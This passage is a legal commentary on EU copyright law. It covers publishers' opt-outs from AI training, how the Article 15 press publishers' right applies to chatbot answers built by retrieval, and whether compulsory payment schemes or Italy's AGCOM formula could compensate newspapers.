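For articles on the open web, the directive calls for publishers to reserve their rights in machine-readable form. They usually use robots.txt, a small file on a website that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts this method and also Google-Extended, the setting Google offers for the purpose. Even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

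Whether a developer can rely on the exception depends partly on when it copied the work. Suppose the newspaper with the bridge story publishes it in May 2026 and opts out in September. A developer that lawfully downloaded the story for training in June could rely on the exception, but one that downloaded it in October could not. It is less clear whether the first developer may use its June copy to train a new model in 2027, because the directive lets developers keep copies for as long as mining requires them. A publisher should therefore opt out before publication and keep dated records of its settings.

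A publisher that never opted out may still have a claim if the developer obtained the article unlawfully. According to Cornelißen, developers cannot rely on the exception if they collect works from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection such as a paywall.

Even a publisher with a valid opt-out has to show that the developer copied its work, which Like Company could not do. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Szpunar refers rightholders to it. But a summary can reveal that a developer used a website without specifying which articles it took or when. A developer that did all its copying outside the EU can also argue that EU rights do not apply there.

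The two-year term further reduces the value of the Article 15 right. In December 2026 the right covers only articles published since the start of 2024, which leaves out most of a newspaper's archive. A developer that copies the bridge story in 2029 does not infringe the Article 15 right, whether or not the publisher has opted out, although the story is still under copyright. Expiry does not cancel a claim over earlier copying.

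### When a chatbot's answer uses an article

Chatbots often answer questions about current events using retrieval-augmented generation, which Google calls grounding. The software searches for relevant web pages and copies text from them into the model's input, which the model uses to write an answer. AI summaries in search engines can work the same way.

This process can copy an article at two points, when the software fetches the page and when the model writes the answer. Szpunar considers the process an online use of a press publication, so Article 15 applies. The chatbot may still not infringe the right, because the right protects the way a publication is written and not the news it reports. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's account of his reasoning, the right is meant to protect the investment in producing a publication without giving publishers a monopoly on the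 news.

On his test, a chatbot needs permission in either of these situations:

- It gains access to the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or an effective technical block on crawlers.
- Its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to such an extent that the user no longer needs the original.

The second requires recognisable wording. If a chatbot explains in its own words that the council has closed the bridge, why, and for how long, the reader may have no reason to open the newspaper's site, but the newspaper has no claim. In Meta's case, Szpunar treated this kind of substitution as part of the reason for creating the publishers' right, but here he does not think it is enough.

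Rewording doesn't automatically protect the chatbot either, as Rijo notes. A long investigation has its own structure, choice of scenes and quotations, and phrasing. An answer could change many of the words and still follow the investigation closely. Short news items are harder to protect because there are few ways to report a simple fact, such as a bridge closure.

The exclusion for very short extracts also applies to chatbots. Bonadio and Guadamuz argue that paraphrased summaries within that limit fall outside Article 15. This is persuasive for a sentence or two, but a two-hundred-word answer that follows the article paragraph by paragraph is not very short, even if it is called a summary.

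Szpunar's test for answers closely resembles Italy's definition of a very short extract, since both depend on whether the reader still needs the article. An Italian court could therefore have to answer that question twice, first to decide whether the exclusion applies and then whether the answer reproduces the article.

The table applies his test to the bridge story, assuming that the newspaper has given no permission.

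| What the chatbot does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Reads the open page and gives the closure dates in its own words | Free, because it restates facts |
| Quotes one short sentence and links to the article | Probably a very short extract |
| Retells the whole article in recognisably similar language | Reproduction |
| Gets around a paywall, then states only the dates | The retrieval infringes, even though the answer alone would not |

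To prove that the chatbot also makes the article available to the public, the newspaper would have to show that the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to questions about it. One saved conversation might prove a reproduction, but to show a pattern the newspaper would have to put many questions to the chatbot, on different days and in different words. It should keep each question with the full answer and a copy of the article as it stood at the time.

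Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Cornelißen, who says Szpunar does not specify the measures, suggests limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing answers with the originals. In Szpunar's view, Google seems to have done enough.

The dolphin answer probably does not infringe, so Like Company would need better examples to win. Szpunar advised the Hungarian court that the answer does not appear to meet the test. The pool, for example, was invented, and text that the article never contained cannot reproduce it. Article 15 was not written to address the harm that false summaries can do to a newspaper's reputation.

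### Can publishers refuse?

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. Szpunar rejected this argument. According to Schrepel, he reasoned that the bots that collect pages for chatbots resemble those that index the web for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher that blocks them may rank lower in search results, so leaving its site open is weak evidence that it agrees to let chatbots use its articles.

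He had been more willing to presume consent in Meta's case, where publishers posted articles on Facebook under terms they had accepted. A newspaper that opens its own website to readers has not agreed to such a contract with Google. But standard terms could blur this difference, which is one reason publishers objected to the changes Meta planned in autumn 2026.

Szpunar's conclusion about bargaining power is harder to accept. He believes that his interpretation leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", since chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Schrepel replies that a party is in a strong position when it can walk away with little loss and the other side cannot. A publisher that blocks Google's bots may lose its search traffic, while a chatbot that loses one newspaper can use another. Five competition authorities have examined dealings between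 Google and publishers since 2020, and the opinion cites none of them. It also omits the European Commission's investigation into the same conduct, which opened eleven months before the opinion.

Szpunar's argument works for the press as a whole, because a chatbot without any news sources would give poor answers about current events. It works less well for a single newspaper, because many other websites quickly report the same routine news, such as a bridge closure, though exclusive investigations are an exception. His comments in Meta's case about publishers' dependence on platforms seem closer to the position of most newspapers.

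Better technical controls would help. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, but that the signal does not cover grounding. A newspaper could use it to keep its articles out of future models, but it would not stop chatbots from fetching them to answer questions.

The Meta judgment helps here because it lets states correct for publishers' weak bargaining position. Italy's visibility rule clearly covers Google's search pages, whatever its effect on Facebook's feed. But the rule restrains only the platform, so if a newspaper blocks Google's bot during the talks and disappears from search, Google can say the newspaper caused it.

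### Can a compulsory payment replace consent?

Rosati argues that the Meta judgment rules out proposals to pay rightholders for AI training while taking away their power to refuse it, and she calls such proposals "devoid of legal foundation". The Court refused to let states replace the Article 15 right with a mere claim to payment because that right is preventive, and other exclusive rights in copyright are preventive too.

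The argument is strong against national laws. If Italy let developers train on any newspaper's articles for a rate set by AGCOM, even when the publisher had opted out, it would take away the power to refuse that EU law gives publishers. Italy also could not defend the scheme as a new exception of its own, because member states may not freely add to the exceptions in EU law.

This argument is much weaker against a change in EU law. The Court was explaining what member states must do under the directive as it stands, and the EU legislature can amend the directive. The legislature has replaced a right to refuse with a right to payment before. Where a state allows private copying, for example, a songwriter cannot forbid it but gets a share of a levy. The text and data mining exception already removes the need for consent where a publisher has not opted out, and it does not require payment.

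Supporters of a statutory payment can build a good case on that. Copyright scholars including Christophe Geiger and Martin Senftleben have proposed such payments for generative AI. A developer may train a model on millions of works and cannot negotiate with every small publisher and freelance journalist. A collective tariff would pay people who never heard of robots.txt or who opted out too late. According to Schrepel, Szpunar himself accepts that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs and that a tariff may then be preferable.

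An EU law of this kind would still have to respect the Charter's protection of intellectual property and the three-step test. It would also require a newspaper that sells subscriptions to its own AI service to supply its reporting to competitors at a price set by someone else. AGCOM's slow progress in pricing GEDI's articles alone suggests that a fair tariff for the whole web would be hard to find.

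A less drastic version would keep the existing exception and its opt-out, but publishers who did not opt out would be paid. Because publishers could still refuse to have their work copied, most of Rosati's objection would no longer apply. AI companies would presumably resist paying for copying that they can now do for free.

The European Parliament has taken a position closer to Rosati's. In March 2026 it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that called for fair remuneration but rejected a global licence that would let companies train their systems for a flat fee. The resolution is not law, and the Commission normally has to propose EU legislation before Parliament and the member states can adopt it. The Commission must review the 2019 directive, though no earlier than June 2026, and that review is the natural place to decide whether companies using the mining exception should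 have to pay.

### The Italian formula and a chatbot funded by subscriptions

Suppose an Italian newspaper asks a chatbot company for fair compensation for answers that reuse its articles. If the company sells subscriptions and carries no advertising, several parts of AGCOM's formula do not fit its business.

| Part of AGCOM's method | With a subscription chatbot |
|---|---|
| Platform's advertising revenue | Fails: there is none |
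| The publisher's share of that revenue | Needs a new measure, because one answer may draw on several publishers |
| Removal of unprotected content | Works in principle, but someone has to separate reused wording from restated facts |
| Publisher's revenue from referred readers | Works |
| Views and interactions on the platform | Needs a substitute, such as how often the chatbot retrieves the publisher's pages |
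| Publisher's audience, journalists and age | Work unchanged |

Attribution might be easier for AI answers than for Facebook. If the AI company records which pages its software fetched for each answer, AGCOM would have a direct measure of use, which it lacked for Facebook. But AGCOM could not tell from those records how much of an answer came from each page, or which subscribers would leave if the chatbot lost access to news.

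The referral deduction would probably be small at first, since many users will be content with the answer, but it may grow. Visits from AI platforms reached 1.13 billion in June 2025, up 357 per cent in a year, according to figures from IAB Europe, a digital advertising association, cited by PPC Land.

The missing advertising revenue is the decisive problem. In the invented example below, the company earns €500 million from Italian subscriptions. News accounts for 6 per cent of the chatbot's use, and the newspaper supplies a tenth of that news, so €3 million of the revenue relates to its articles. The newspaper earns €200,000 from readers the chatbot sends to its site. In the last row, only one answer in ten reuses the newspaper's wording, and the referral revenue is reduced in proportion.

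| Revenue that counts | Platform's revenue | Referral revenue | Payment at 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising only, as AGCOM's rules provide | €0 | €200,000 | None |
| Subscriptions, all answers based on the articles | €3m | €200,000 | €1,736,000 |
| Subscriptions, only answers that reuse the wording | €300,000 | €20,000 | €173,600 |

AGCOM could fix the problem in the first row by revising its regulation to include subscriptions. The Court's conditions do not seem to prevent this, because none of them requires the payment to come from advertising. But the newspaper would still face the limit that separates facts from expression, which removes nine-tenths of the payment in this example. AGCOM cannot change that limit, because EU law fixes what the right protects.

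The newspaper might prefer AGCOM's separate rule for media-monitoring and press-review companies. At that rule's minimum of 8 per cent, the payment would be €240,000 on relevant turnover of €3 million, or €24,000 on €300,000. A chatbot that prepares a daily press digest for paying customers resembles those companies, but a general assistant that sometimes answers questions about the news resembles them much less.

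The formula would not work for training even with a different type of revenue. One training run can support every answer a model gives, on any subject, for as long as the company offers the model. No record connects a subscriber's payment to an article that the model processed months earlier, and the Italian rules do not require such a record if training is not an online use.

A chatbot company can also use the zero in the first row to refuse a publisher's request for data. Platforms have to supply only the data necessary for the calculation, so a company with no advertising can reply that the calculation is already complete and that it need not disclose its subscription figures. The newspaper could answer that it needs those figures because the parties may agree on a price by another method. Until AGCOM revises its rules or a court decides the point, the company has the easier argument.
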